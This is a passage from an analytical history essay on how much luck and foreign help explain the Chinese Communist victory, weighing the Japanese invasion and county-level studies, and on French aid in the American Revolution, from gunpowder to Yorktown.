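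Mao had a diplomatic reason to be gracious. The Wilson Center's *Conversation from Mao Zedong's Audience with Japanese Friends* (1961) records him calling on another group of visitors that year to join China against American imperialism. His thanks were ironic, but he may well have believed the underlying claim that his party would not have reached Beijing without the war, which hardly flattered his own generalship. Still, he was speaking to guests sixteen years after the war, and the remark is better evidence of how he liked to explain the victory than of what would have happened without the war.

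### Manchuria, 1945

About a million Soviet troops invaded Manchuria in August 1945. The CCP leadership had told its forces in April to prepare for such an invasion, and on 11 August it ordered them into the region. The Soviet occupation kept the Nationalists out of China's industrial heartland, gave the Communists cover while they established themselves, and supplied them with captured Japanese weapons. The party could now turn its guerrillas into an army capable of besieging cities.

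The CCP did not influence Stalin's decision to attack Japan. It did seek his help in Manchuria, but could not take that help for granted. Dikötter stresses that Stalin kept looking for other partners in China up to 1949.

The United States supported the Nationalists less generously than the Soviet Union supported the Communists. It pressed Chiang to form a coalition with the Communists, and in September 1946 it stopped selling him arms while they were still receiving Soviet weapons. Dikötter blames American misjudgment for some of what followed. In *How Communism conquered China*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, Clark Aoqi Wu doubts that a better-informed American government would have done much more. The United States was demobilising and considered Europe and Japan more important, and Congress was unlikely to pay for a huge intervention in China.

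The CCP needed one very large piece of luck, Japan's expansion, which lay behind nearly all of these events. It gave Zhang Xueliang his grievance and Stalin his reason to want a united front in China. It led to the invasion, to the Pacific war and so to Ichi-Go, and it gave the Soviet Union an enemy to attack in Manchuria. Once Japan had set out to dominate East Asia, the later events became much more likely. An observer in early 1936 who gave each of five such events an even chance and treated them as independent would therefore have put the chance of all five too low, at about 3%.

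### Who deserves the credit

Dikötter's *Red Dawn Over China* (2026) gives the Communists less credit than Iwatani does, who sees shrewd calculation as well as luck. Dikötter told The Wire China that China had a "military conquest", not a social revolution, and he compared the party with the Communist parties that the Soviet army installed in Poland and East Germany. The Hoover Institution's summary of the book describes the victory as unlikely without Soviet money and arms. Dikötter also emphasises the party's readiness to use terror. In 1948 the Communist general Lin Biao starved the Manchurian city of Changchun into surrender, killing about 160,000 civilians, and Dikötter believes the example persuaded commanders elsewhere to give up.

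The Soviet part of this argument is strong for 1936 and for 1945 onwards, but weaker for the years between. Soviet support stopped in 1941, when the CCP was in serious trouble, yet the party was far larger by the end of the war. The comparison with Poland is also overstated, since Soviet troops did not conquer China south of Manchuria for the CCP.

Mitter argues that ideology set the Communists apart from the warlord armies of the period, for which few people would have risked execution. He also credits Lin Biao, Zhu De, Peng Dehuai and Mao with tactical skill and an ability to learn from their military mistakes. Violence alone cannot explain the Communists' victory, because their rivals were violent too.

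Wu's sharper point is that Dikötter's low membership figures don't prove the party lacked appeal. In 1939 it had only 264 members among the nearly seven million people of Gansu province, but it was built on Lenin's model, in which a small, disciplined group directs a much larger population. Senior Nationalist officers also passed their army's plans to the Communists during the civil war, and Wu asks how a party with no appeal could have recruited so many agents in the enemy's command. That is a good answer to the claim that hardly anyone was drawn to Communism, though it is stronger evidence of the party's appeal to educated officers than to peasants.

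Other historians start with the failures of Chiang's government. Chatwin complains that Dikötter gives too little attention to inflation, corruption and the loss of legitimacy under the Nationalists. He quotes Mitter's earlier judgment that in 1946 the government "seemed determined to alienate as many sectors of society as possible". The CIA veteran Petersen, in a review of *Red Dawn Over China*, also thinks Dikötter's focus on Moscow and brutality distorts their importance, and names Nationalist misrule and the global depression among the other causes.

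It is hard to say how much the Nationalists were to blame for their defeat. Mitter writes that eight years of war with Japan had exhausted the government, so some of what looks like incompetence in 1946 was a lasting effect of the invasion. But Japan did not make Chiang's officials corrupt, and a better government might have kept the loyalty of the peasants in Henan.

Good evidence from the countryside supports those who credit the party's organisation. Michael Lindsay, whom Woodmansee quotes, thought the Communists came to dominate the resistance in north China because they governed better than their rivals. By his account, in 1941 a peasant in a well-run Communist area paid about 5% of income in tax and a well-off landlord about 45%. In Opper's theory, such policies also affect whether a movement can survive defeat. He argues that a movement that unites many social groups can lose territory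 and recover, while one that rules only by coercion falls apart after a military defeat because civilians go over to the government.

The CCP's own record seems to suggest that moderate government helped it survive. In the south-east it took the property of landlords and rich peasants and often harmed middle peasants, and its state collapsed in 1934. In the north it governed more moderately, and it survived 1941 even after losing more than a third of the population under its control. The comparison is imperfect because the Japanese were burning villages and shooting their inhabitants, which gave northern peasants a strong reason to stay with the guerrillas whatever the tax rates.

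### Would Chiang have won without Xi'an and the invasion?

There is a strong case that Chiang's Nationalist army would have destroyed the Communists if he had not been kidnapped, and Chatwin thinks it probably would have. Chiang had about two million soldiers, roughly twenty times even the higher estimates of Communist strength. He had also found a method that worked in the south-east, and the Communists' new base was so barren that the Red Army had needed money from Moscow to buy food. The Communists could have made another long march, but they had lost most of the people who set out on the last one.

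The Communists might have survived further attacks, since Chiang had already failed many times to destroy them. He did not catch their main army in 1935, when it was down to about 10,000 exhausted people. Guerrilla bands in the south fought on for three years after that army left. By late 1936 the generals nearest to the Communist base had made private truces with the party, so Chiang would have needed to bring in other troops and perhaps fight Zhang first. Moscow might also have kept sending money, though Stalin cared more about having Chiang as an ally.

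The Japanese invasion probably mattered more than the kidnapping. If the kidnapping had never happened and Japan had still invaded in July 1937, Chiang would have had less than seven months to destroy the Communists. His successful campaign against them in the south-east had taken longer than that. They could well have held out until the war began, and Chiang would then have had the same reasons to come to terms with them.

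If the kidnapping had happened without the invasion, the truce looks fragile. It rested on a verbal promise whose terms suited neither side, and Chiang could have broken it once he had dealt with Zhang. With neither event, he would probably have taken the northern base within a year or two. Some Communists would have survived in the hills or fled to the Soviet Union, very far from ruling China. To win, the party needed an army many times larger and a much weaker opponent, and it is hard to see what other than the invasion could have given it both by 1949. The invasion is therefore much more likely than the kidnapping to have been necessary for the Communist victory.

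## Testing the effect of Japan's invasion county by county

If the invasion helped the Communists by changing life in the villages, the Communists should have grown faster where the Japanese army arrived. Two teams of researchers have compared counties to find out whether this happened and, if so, why. Historians have disputed the reason since the 1960s.

Chalmers Johnson argued in *Peasant Nationalism and Communist Power* (1962) that Japan's invasion turned peasants into nationalists. He thought that before 1937 they cared about local matters and had little sense of China as a nation. Then Japanese soldiers killed their neighbours, Nationalist officials fled, and the CCP offered to lead the resistance. In his view, the party's social programme had little to do with its success, because the party had tried land revolution before the war and lost.

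Mark Selden gave much more credit to reform in *The Yenan Way in Revolutionary China* (1971). During the war the party lowered rents and interest and moved part of the tax burden from the poor to the rich. In *Yan'an Communism Reconsidered* (1995), Selden defended most of this argument and added that tax reform had reached more people than lower rents had, since most households in north China rented no land.

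Selden also raised several objections to Johnson. In 1942 and 1943, when Japanese attacks were at their worst, the population of the Communist bases in north China fell from 44 million to 25 million, although Johnson's theory seems to predict that brutality would strengthen them. Between half a million and a million Chinese served in Japanese-sponsored forces. And if the invasion made peasants patriotic, the internationally recognised government should have gained at least as much as a small rebel party. The objection about the government is harder for Johnson to answer than the one about the shrinking bases, because villagers may hate an army that has driven their guerrillas away, which makes the bases' losses weak evidence against him.

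The two men had also studied different places. Selden's book was mainly about the region around Yan'an, which Japan bombed and blockaded but hardly invaded, so reform was bound to stand out there. Johnson drew heavily on Japanese intelligence files, which dealt with resistance in occupied territory.

The two explanations are compatible. As early as 1940, George Taylor, who had visited the guerrillas, called Japanese brutality "an excellent argument for the guerrillas", provided they had been in a district long enough to organise it. A third possibility is that villagers were falling back on old habits of local self-defence. *Peasant Mobilization in North China and the Origins of Yenan Communism* (1976) attributes this view to the historian Tetsuya Kataoka, who still agreed with Johnson that the war was crucial.

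### Comparing neighbours across the 1940 line

Chen and Kung (2026), in *The Rise of the Chinese Communist Party*, tested Johnson's hypothesis by comparing counties on either side of the line the Japanese army had reached by 1940. They found that the CCP grew significantly more on the occupied side. The detailed figures here are from their April 2024 draft of the article.

Japan targeted cities, railways and the northern plains, which differed from the mountains of the south-west long before the war, so comparing all occupied counties with all unoccupied ones would be misleading. Chen and Kung therefore used a spatial regression discontinuity design, which tests for a sudden change at a boundary, in this case the edge of the occupied area. Climate, soil and wealth tend to change gradually from one county to the next, so if Communist strength jumped at that boundary, occupation is the most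 likely cause.

Chen and Kung drew the line using records of the date each county fell. They used latitude and longitude to allow for gradual changes across the country, and divided the line into 100-kilometre segments to compare each county with others nearby. They then narrowed the sample from 1,708 counties to the 540 within 100 kilometres of the line, a distance of about two counties on each side.

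The study uses the 1940 line because the Japanese and the Nationalists had fought nearly all the battles that had fixed it by then. The CCP launched its first large offensive only that August. A later line might have depended on where the Communists were already strong, which would have confused cause and effect.

The method fails if something else changed abruptly at the line. Chen and Kung checked 19 other features of the counties, including rainfall, ruggedness, population density, tenancy, land tax and the number of schools, and found no significant jump in any of them. Refugees crossing the line could also have blurred the comparison, but leaving out the counties closest to it made little difference to the results.

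No county-level records of wartime party membership exist, so Chen and Kung used three substitutes. The first is the number of senior cadres from each county, meaning people who joined the Communist forces during the war and were colonels or higher by 1949. The second is whether the county had a party committee, the highest form of local party organisation, by the end of 1940. The third is the size of any Communist guerrilla base in the county, taken from a Japanese military map of 1940.

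All three measures have weaknesses. The count of senior cadres leaves out recruits who died or were never promoted, and people who joined early had more time to rise. Japanese officers probably knew more about guerrillas behind their own lines than beyond them, so their map may exaggerate the difference in guerrilla bases between the two areas. The records of party committees come from the party's own archives, so they shouldn't have that problem.

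### How large the effect was

The 2024 draft finds that, within 100 kilometres of the line, occupied counties had a 3.4% higher density of senior cadres and 22.6% larger guerrilla bases than unoccupied ones. They were also 9.7 percentage points more likely to have a party committee. The average for all counties in this group was 37%.

The 3.4% figure makes the effect on senior cadres look much smaller than it was. Chen and Kung measured cadres per 1,000 people and added one before taking logarithms, so the percentage applies mostly to the added one. In a county of average population, occupation was associated with about ten more senior cadres, slightly more than the average number across all the counties compared. The percentage for guerrilla bases is also hard to interpret, because most counties had no base.

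The result for senior cadres is the most robust of the three. It barely changes when Chen and Kung vary the width of the band or the way they allow for location. The result for party committees falls just short of statistical significance within 100 kilometres but is clearly significant in wider bands. The result for guerrilla bases is the weakest. Chen and Kung tried six other ways of allowing for location within 100 kilometres, and only three gave a significant effect.

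The result also depends on the year chosen. When Chen and Kung used the 1939 line instead of the 1940 one, they found no significant effect on senior cadres or party committees, although the Japanese held almost the same share of counties in both years. An earlier draft, *The Rise of Communism in China* (Chen and Kung 2020), put the effect at 5.4% for senior cadres and 10.3% for guerrilla bases. The direction of the effect has stayed the same across versions, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

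Chen and Kung also ran a placebo test, looking for the same jump before the war, when occupation could not have caused it. The gap in senior cadres was 0.1%, and counties that Japan would later occupy were 2 percentage points less likely to have had a party committee before the Long March. Neither gap was significant, so the Japanese had not happened to stop at the edge of an old Communist stronghold.

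Chen and Kung also treat the placebo test as evidence against those who stress the party's social and economic programme. That doesn't follow, because the test compares the two sides of the line before 1937, and Selden was writing mainly about reforms the party carried out during the war. Those reforms could have been one of the ways the party grew once the Japanese arrived.

One stretch of the line allows a better test than the rest, because neither side's preference for particular counties did much to determine where it ran. In June 1938 Chiang had the dikes of the Yellow River breached at Huayuankou to stop the Japanese advance. The flood killed an estimated 400,000 to 500,000 people and halted the Japanese army there. Among the 151 counties within 100 kilometres of this stretch, the occupied ones again had more senior cadres, though the effect was less than half as large as along the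 whole line. The occupied counties were also 33.5 percentage points more likely to have a party committee, and the effect on guerrilla bases was about three times as large as elsewhere.

Chen and Kung tested whether Chiang's flood helped the Communists by turning its victims against him. They found that flooded counties were not significantly more Communist than others nearby. With so few counties, the test could have missed a moderate effect, but it provides no evidence that anger over the flood explains the gap.

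Chen and Kung also found that the formerly occupied counties had significantly more party members per person for decades after the war. Existing members recruiting their neighbours may explain some of this difference, but it suggests that the party had established itself locally during the war.

### The power vacuum behind Japanese lines

Japan conquered far more land than it could govern. It sent up to 1.18 million soldiers to China, but they mostly held towns and railways. In the northern province of Shanxi they were present in only 20 of 105 counties. The Nationalist army had retreated to the south-west with many landlords and officials, which left villages without a government or anyone to defend them.

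The Japanese filled part of the gap with about 600,000 "puppet" troops, Chinese soldiers they had captured from the Nationalists or taken over from local warlords. These men garrisoned more than two-thirds of the occupied counties. They fought less well than the Japanese and had less reason to fight. In other occupied counties Nationalist guerrillas had stayed behind, and the CCP had agreed not to fight them. Chen and Kung compared each kind of occupied county with unoccupied ones near the line. "Unclear" in the table means the difference could easily be due to chance.

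| Occupied counties with | Senior cadres | Chance of a party committee | Guerrilla base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppet garrison | +3.4% | +10.5 points | +26.0% |
| Japanese garrison | +3.2% | +3.4 points (unclear) | −4.0% (unclear) |
| No Nationalist guerrillas | +4.2% | +19.0 points | +30.1% |
| Nationalist guerrillas | +0.3% (unclear) | −24.5 points | −5.0% (unclear) |

Chen and Kung conclude that the Communists took advantage of the weaker garrisons, but the evidence near the line is mixed. Counties there with Japanese garrisons produced almost as many extra senior cadres as those with puppet troops. Party committees and guerrilla bases do seem to have done better under puppet garrisons, as one would expect, since an enemy garrison could break them up. But Japanese troops garrisoned fewer than 80 counties in the whole sample, too few for a precise comparison.

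The Nationalist guerrillas seem to have made a much larger difference. In occupied counties where they stayed, the CCP gained nothing detectable from the occupation and was much less likely to set up a party committee than in unoccupied counties. The CCP seems to have benefited from the occupation only where it had also removed the Nationalists.

The Nationalists may have stayed where they were already popular, or where the Communists were unusually weak, so their presence may not explain the whole difference. Still, the pattern helps answer Selden's question about why patriotism did not save the government. In most occupied counties the government had left, so villagers who wanted to resist had only one organised party to join. Chen and Kung cite the historian Lucien Bianco, who thought the Nationalists had missed a huge opportunity by not fighting as guerrillas behind Japanese lines.

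In the model's terms, the CCP's capacity to exploit the invasion varied from county to county. This variation came partly from a large recruitment drive that the party's leaders ordered in March 1938, and partly from the Nationalists' decision to retreat, which the CCP did not control.

### Did suffering turn peasants into nationalists?

Chen and Kung's other explanation is closer to Johnson's. They used records of civilian deaths and reported rapes to measure what each county had suffered. Within 100 kilometres of the line, occupation had a larger effect on the number of senior cadres in counties where the Japanese had killed more civilians. The effects on senior cadres and guerrilla bases were also larger in counties with more reported rapes. The effect on party committees was not larger in counties that had suffered more.

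However, Japanese troops often attacked villages they suspected of helping Communists, so Communist strength could have led to the deaths. Chen and Kung tried to rule this out by checking whether earlier Communist strength predicted the number of deaths. Neither the presence of a base before the war nor the size of a county's guerrilla base in 1938 or 1939 did. But the size of the base in 1940 did, as one would expect if the Japanese were taking revenge for the Hundred Regiments campaign of that year. Some of the link between suffering and Communist strength may therefore exist because guerrilla activity provoked the killings.

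Even if suffering did produce recruits, they may not have been nationalists. A young man whose village had been burned might have joined the guerrillas because they had rifles. A link between suffering and recruitment would therefore fit Kataoka's account of self-defence as well as Johnson's account of nationalism. Nobody surveyed these villagers at the time, and counts of deaths and officers don't show whether recruits joined out of patriotism or fear.

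### Ninety-three counties in central China

A second comparison covers 93 counties in the central provinces of Henan, Anhui and Jiangsu, where the Japanese, the Nationalists and the Communists were competing for control. It follows each county from year to year, comparing it before and after the Japanese took its main town. The calculation removes the effects of features that stayed the same, such as a county's hills or its distance from the coast, and of changes that affected every county in the same year.

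A county counts as Communist-controlled if it had a Communist county committee, which the party normally set up only after gaining firm control and abolished if it lost that control. If the Japanese held the county town in one year, the odds of Communist control in the next were about 2.5 times as high. That would raise a 50% chance of control to 72%. The result applies only to contested counties, because the analysis could not include another 61 in the three provinces whose status never changed.

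Evidence from these counties gives little support to Johnson's theory. If peasants had rallied to the party because it led the resistance, Communist control should have followed Communist attacks on the Japanese and successful army recruitment. Neither predicted control a year later. This is only a rough test, since attacks could have won the party admirers while also provoking reprisals that destroyed its committees.

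Reform and mobilisation did predict Communist control. Mobilisation here means setting up peasant and women's associations and collecting money and grain. But this does not prove Selden right, because control may also have led to reform. A party that already ran a county could lower its rents, and would probably still run it a year later. The share of tenant farmers, which should matter according to Marxist accounts, made no clear difference.

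State centralisation was also a strong predictor. In the early 1930s the Nationalists tried to extend their power into the villages, partly by organising peasants into militias. After a Japanese occupation, counties with more militiamen per head or heavier tax surcharges were more likely to go Communist. One explanation is that the Nationalists had replaced respected local families with new officials who preyed on the peasants, and some of those families then changed sides. There are no figures on such splits, so the evidence for them is indirect.

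Xue Huafu's career shows how this could happen. He came from a family of scholars in Lianshui, a heavily taxed county in Jiangsu. In 1936 he became head of a district there and dismissed six township chiefs for abusing the peasants. The chiefs protested, and he resigned after four months, so his quarrel with the local Nationalists began before the war. When the Japanese took the county town in 1939, he responded by raising a guerrilla battalion. The Nationalists gave him a post and then tried to absorb his men, but he refused and took his battalion over to the Communists, partly because two former party members among his officers persuaded him. In 1940 he became Lianshui's first magistrate under Communist rule.

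Both comparisons support the main finding that Communist growth followed Japanese occupation. One compared places on either side of a line in a single year and the other tracked counties over time, so a flaw in either method is unlikely to have produced the result.

The two studies measured different things, so their results on nationalism may not conflict. Chen and Kung looked at what the Japanese had done to civilians, while the comparison of 93 counties looked at what the Communists had done against the Japanese. They also used different measures of Communist strength, except that both included party committees. On that measure, Chen and Kung did not find that suffering added to the effect of occupation either. Suffering may have brought recruits into the Communist army without helping the party to govern, in which case the results could both be right.

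Region may also matter. Much of the line in Chen and Kung's comparison ran through the north, where Communist bases were well established by 1939. In the three central provinces, control changed hands more often, and the party had to win over men like Xue who had their own soldiers. Local alliances may well have mattered more there than popular feeling.

### What the comparisons leave out

The war also affected the unoccupied counties next to the line, so they don't show how the Communists would have fared without Japan's invasion. The Communists there, too, benefited from Chiang's truce and from his best troops being busy elsewhere. These shared benefits cancel out when researchers subtract one side of the line from the other, and the year-by-year comparison removes them too. The war may therefore have helped the party much more than the gap between counties suggests.

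The gap between occupied and unoccupied counties could also exaggerate how much the party gained from the invasion. The party had a limited number of organisers and sent many of them behind Japanese lines. Without occupied territory, some of them would have recruited elsewhere, so part of the growth in occupied counties may have come at the expense of other counties. The county figures do not show which of these errors is larger.

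Iwatani and others who think the war saved the party are making a claim about the whole country, and the evidence for it still comes from the history of 1936 and 1937. The party could recruit in the occupied counties after 1937 only because it still had leaders and an army to send there. The county records add to that history by showing that Chiang's government surveyed local taxes in 1932 and 1933 to prepare for reforms that the war interrupted. Those reforms might have removed some of the grievances the Communists later drew on.

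## French intervention in the American Revolution

The American rebels asked France to join their war, whereas the CCP had not asked Japan to invade China. The rebels began seeking foreign help before they declared independence.

Fighting between Britain and its thirteen North American colonies broke out in April 1775. The Continental Congress, the colonies' joint assembly, made George Washington commander of a new army that June and declared independence in July 1776. Britain had the world's strongest navy and sent its largest overseas army up to that time. The Americans had almost no navy and little money or industry. France had lost Canada to Britain in the Seven Years' War, which ended in 1763, and wanted its rival weakened.

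France helped the Americans over six years. It began secretly sending gunpowder and guns in 1776, formed an open alliance with them in February 1778, and later sent money, an army and finally a large fleet. The Americans might have managed without some of this help but not without other parts of it.

### Gunpowder and muskets, 1775 to 1777

In August 1775 Washington ordered a count of his army's gunpowder and learned that it had about half a pound per man. One of his generals wrote that Washington then did not speak for half an hour. Dick (2013), in *The Gunpowder Shortage*, explains that the colonists had let their powder mills decay because British powder was cheaper. Only one mill was working in 1775. The main obstacle to making more powder was saltpetre, which took the colonists six months or longer to extract from urine-soaked soil. They were desperate enough to raid the British magazine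 on Bermuda, where some of the islanders helped them steal about a hundred barrels.

Foreign merchants aided the Americans before any foreign government did. According to HistoryNet, representatives of a shipping firm in Nantes reached Washington's headquarters in December 1775 to arrange secret supplies, and ships were already bringing powder from the Dutch island of St Eustatius. The French government began its own covert aid in the spring of 1776. Congress sent the merchant Silas Deane to Paris, where he worked with the playwright Pierre-Augustin Caron de Beaumarchais, who had set up a front company to ship French arms. Wagner's *Logistics and The Continental Army Part IV* describes one large order of 200 cannon, 30 mortars, 30,000 muskets and 200 tons of powder that left France in 1777.

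*The Supply of Gunpowder in 1776* (Stephenson, 1925) reports that 90 per cent of American gunpowder in the first two and a half years of the war, up to the end of 1777, was either imported or made in America from imported saltpetre. The figure includes imports from every country, but writers on the Revolution often say that 90 per cent of American gunpowder came from France.

Later estimates are similar. Wagner puts American gunpowder production through 1777 at just over 800,000 pounds, about 80 per cent of it from imported ingredients. Barna (1984), in *A Most Intricate Department*, gives 2,290,877 pounds and says the colonies had made about a third of what they needed. His wording is ambiguous, but the two accounts agree if the 2,290,877 pounds is the total supply.

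| Gunpowder available through 1777 | Pounds (approximate) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Imported ready-made, captured or already in store | 1,490,000 | 65% |
| Made in America from imported ingredients | 640,000 | 28% |
| Made in America from local ingredients | 160,000 | 7% |

About nine-tenths of the powder depended on imports, but the French share was smaller. Dick credits Deane with arranging almost a million pounds. Smithsonian magazine's *How an American Merchant, a French Official and a Pioneering Chemist Smuggled Much-Needed Gunpowder* puts French deliveries by the end of 1777 at about two million pounds, along with 60,000 firearms. Two million pounds is more than all the ready-made powder in the table, so it is probably too high unless it includes saltpetre.

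The percentage has since appeared in other claims. Revolutionary War Journal's *Gunpowder and its Supply in the American Revolution* applies it both to the whole war and to France's West Indian colonies alone. American Battlefield Trust's *The Tipping Point* gives a similar but separate figure for weapons in a single campaign, estimating that up to nine in ten American soldiers at the Battle of Saratoga carried French arms.

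After 1777 a lack of weapons was a less serious danger. Washington's main army received 12,000 muskets for that year's campaign, more than its usual number of soldiers, but it soon needed more because it had too few armourers to mend broken muskets and militiamen took theirs home. Barna found from the supply department's ledgers that after reforms in 1778 the department kept the army well armed, apart from local shortages. There was still too little powder for a siege of New York in 1780, but by then a lack of pay and food was a greater danger to the army.

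### Saratoga and the alliance

France armed the rebels for almost two years without joining the war. Benjamin Franklin, already famous in Europe as a scientist, arrived in Paris in December 1776 to seek an alliance and charmed French society. The government still hesitated, because an alliance would mean war with Britain and the Americans looked likely to lose.

In 1777 General John Burgoyne led a British army south from Canada to cut New England off from the other colonies. The Americans stopped him near Saratoga, New York, in September, beat him again in October and forced his whole army to surrender. Burgoyne had counted on some support from the south, but the main British army under William Howe had gone to capture Philadelphia instead. That mistake and gunpowder from France both contributed to the American victory.

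Deane, Franklin and Arthur Lee signed two treaties with France on 6 February 1778. *How a Treaty With France Helped Secure American Independence*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, sets out the main terms. France recognised the United States, and the two countries agreed to fight together if Britain went to war with France. Neither would make peace until Britain had accepted American independence. France told Britain in March that it had recognised the new country, and Britain declared war four days later.

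Saratoga changed the French calculation because it showed that the Americans could defeat a British army and raised the possibility that Britain would offer them generous terms. If the Americans accepted, France would lose its chance to split the British empire.

The French had taken an interest in an American revolt long before Saratoga. Their agents were scouting the colonies as early as 1764, according to American Battlefield Trust's *Strange Bedfellows*. The foreign minister, the Comte de Vergennes, disliked republics. According to History News Network's *Few Want to Admit It, but the French Saved America*, he hoped the rebellion would drain British strength and give France time to rebuild its navy and reorganise its army for an eventual war. The historian Jonathan Dull has argued that the navy's readiness by early 1778 did much to determine the date of the alliance. If so, Saratoga may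 have brought the alliance forward by only a few months. Even that could have mattered, since the Americans might otherwise have lost heart or come to terms with Britain before France joined them.

The Americans had sought French entry into the war, but the final decision was France's. Louis XVI's finance minister, Turgot, warned in 1776 that the country could not afford a war, and the 1.3 billion livres that France eventually spent did help bankrupt the monarchy. If Louis had listened to him, France might have gone on sending only muskets. During the American Civil War, the Confederacy also sought European recognition but never got it.

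The Americans were lucky that Britain had a strong rival in France. The two countries had fought two major wars in the previous forty years, which made another likely. A colony rebelling against a power with no such rival would have been much less likely to get outside help, however good its diplomats. The Americans also recognised the rivalry and used it from the start.

French gunpowder helped the Americans win at Saratoga, and that victory helped bring France into the war. In the model's terms, the first small piece of luck lowered the defeat rate and made a larger one, French intervention, more likely.

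The alliance turned a colonial revolt into a world war. It relieved the Americans before any French regiment had fought beside them. In June 1778 Britain gave up Philadelphia, less than nine months after capturing it, partly to free troops for the Caribbean. Spain joined the war as France's ally in 1779, and Britain was at war with the Dutch Republic by the end of 1780. The wider war forced Britain to defend Gibraltar, its Caribbean sugar islands and its possessions in India, as well as its own coast.

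Direct military help was disappointing at first. In August 1778 a French fleet sailed from Rhode Island to meet the British, but a storm scattered both fleets before a full battle. The French then withdrew to Boston for repairs, and the first joint campaign failed. In 1780 General Rochambeau landed in Rhode Island with more than 5,000 French soldiers, but the British still controlled the sea, and his army did little for a year. In a 1781 letter, Franklin blamed British naval superiority for wasting the expensive preparations of 1780, when the Americans had gathered an army near New York but could not use it.

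### Washington's letters of early 1781

By January 1781 the American army was close to breaking up. Many soldiers had not been paid for nearly a year, and they lacked winter clothes and often food. On New Year's Day the Pennsylvania regiments mutinied, killed some of their officers and set off for Philadelphia with six cannon. Washington's letters from these weeks, collected in *George Washington* (Washington 1988), show how much he thought he needed French help. On 5 January he warned the New England states that the army could not hold together much longer without at least three months' pay and better supplies.

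Washington gave his fullest estimate in a letter of 15 January to John Laurens, a young officer whom Congress was sending to Paris. He wrote that the war effort had "exceeded the natural abilities of this country" and that help from abroad was now indispensable. Congress had printed unbacked paper money, which had lost its value. The states had then tried to feed the army by requisitioning crops, which angered farmers without producing enough. Few Americans had money to lend. Washington feared that people might think they had "only exchanged one tyranny for another".

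Washington put a large loan first among his requests. He thought that without it the Americans might make only "a feeble and expiring effort" in the next campaign, which would probably be their last, but that with it they could fight for as long as the British chose to. He next asked for permanent naval superiority on the American coast, because he didn't see how Britain could feed a large army there if it lost control of the sea. He also wanted more French troops, but not if sending them meant a smaller loan. He thought the money needed to ship a French soldier across the Atlantic and keep him there would do more good if the Americans could spend it on their own army.

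This is strong testimony from the person best placed to know, but Washington had a motive to make things sound desperate. The draft, recorded as *George Washington to Lieutenant Colonel John Laurens*, is in the handwriting of Washington and his aide Alexander Hamilton. According to *Naval Operations in 1781*, Vergennes later received the letter, so it was both a plea to the French government and a briefing for Laurens. As anyone asking for a loan might, Washington also assured his readers that most Americans still supported independence and that a country with so much good land would easily repay its debts.

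He sounded less dependent when he wrote to Americans. On 4 February he told John Sullivan, now a member of Congress, that only bad management had put the cause in distress, and that he had "no doubt of our abilities or resources", provided the country organised them. On 28 February he told his stepson that the war might have ended happily years earlier if the states had raised a permanent army, and blamed short enlistments and reliance on militia for bringing the cause "to the verge of ruin".

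The letters are hard to reconcile completely. To Laurens, Washington had admitted some financial mistakes but blamed most of the trouble on a lack of wealth. Perhaps he thought that Americans could win with their own resources if Congress had the power to tax and command the states. Congress did not have that power and would not get it in time. In that case, the country needed France in 1781 partly because of its own political choices. The mutinies, at least, were real, and New Jersey troops mutinied after the Pennsylvanians before the end of the month.

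John Adams, who was trying to borrow money in Europe and did not have to keep unpaid soldiers in camp through the winter, was more confident. In a letter printed in the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Papers of John Adams, volume 10*, he wrote that the Americans "shall wade through" even without a loan, though a loan would make the war easier and safer.

Laurens reached France on 9 March. Congress had sent him to ask for a loan, military supplies, clothing and more help from the French fleet, according to ALSSAR's *Colonel John Laurens sets sail for France on the USS Alliance*. France provided money, but Franklin had been pressing for the same things for months and deserves much of the credit. Laurens cannot have been responsible for the fleet that Admiral de Grasse took out of Brest on 22 March, because nobody could have fitted out a fleet of that size in thirteen days.

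### Yorktown

In the summer of 1781 the British general Charles Cornwallis occupied Yorktown, a small port on Virginia's York River, near the mouth of Chesapeake Bay. The position was safe as long as the British navy could reach it. Washington wanted to attack New York and had made no plan to besiege Yorktown. He and Rochambeau had asked de Grasse to bring his fleet north from the Caribbean, and Rochambeau had privately recommended the Chesapeake. De Grasse chose the Chesapeake after talks in what is now Haiti with Francisco de Saavedra, a Spanish official. Washington learned of the choice in mid-August. He marched south with Rochambeau's army and about 2,500 of his own soldiers, leaving most of his army on the Hudson. Other American troops were already in Virginia under the Marquis de Lafayette, a young French volunteer.

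De Grasse reached Chesapeake Bay at the end of August with 28 large warships and more than 3,000 soldiers. On 5 September he fought a British fleet of 19 ships off the entrance and damaged it badly enough that it returned to New York, leaving Cornwallis cut off at Yorktown. About 8,000 French soldiers and a slightly larger number of American regulars, with some 3,000 militia, then closed in by land. Washington relied heavily on Rochambeau, who had taken part in 14 sieges. Cornwallis asked for terms on 17 October and surrendered two days later with more than 7,000 men.

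The French contribution at Yorktown was at least as large as the American. More Frenchmen than Americans died in the fighting on land and at sea. Washington thanked de Grasse and Rochambeau warmly, and told Congress that victory had come at "an earlier period than my most sanguine Hopes had induced me to expect".

Few people knew the war was nearly over. The British still held New York, Charleston and Savannah. In a letter reproduced in Lost History's *Tributes to de Grasse*, the Americans asked de Grasse to bring a superior fleet back to the Chesapeake by the end of the following May. He never did, because the British defeated and captured him in the Caribbean in April 1782. His loss hardly mattered to the Americans by then, since the House of Commons had voted against continuing the offensive war in America and the prime minister, Lord North, had resigned. The fall of North's government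 was partly an induced event, because years of expensive war had worn down his majority before Yorktown destroyed it.

### Wind, fog and timing

Smaller accidents also helped the Americans, and some popular histories give them nearly as much weight as the alliance. These accidents varied considerably in how much they affected the war.

The most dangerous moment came in August 1776, when Howe beat Washington on Long Island and pinned about 9,000 Americans against the East River at Brooklyn. A north-easterly wind kept British warships from sailing up the river behind them. On the night of 29 August Washington began ferrying his men to Manhattan in boats crewed largely by Massachusetts fishermen. The wind and current hampered the sailing boats at first, but the wind shifted during the night and eased the crossing. At dawn fog hid the last regiments from the British, and nearly everyone escaped.

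The Americans would have lost the whole force only if the wind had shifted a day or two earlier, letting the warships get between Brooklyn and Manhattan. Without the fog they would probably have lost only the rearguard. Howe could also have captured most of them without any change in the weather by storming their lines straight after the battle, but he chose to dig trenches. Washington was there with roughly half his army, and losing that force might well have ended organised resistance around New York. However, the other half was still on Manhattan, and Congress could have raised more men. The wind was probably the most important weather of the war, but Washington needed it only because he had put so many men on an island against an enemy with a navy.

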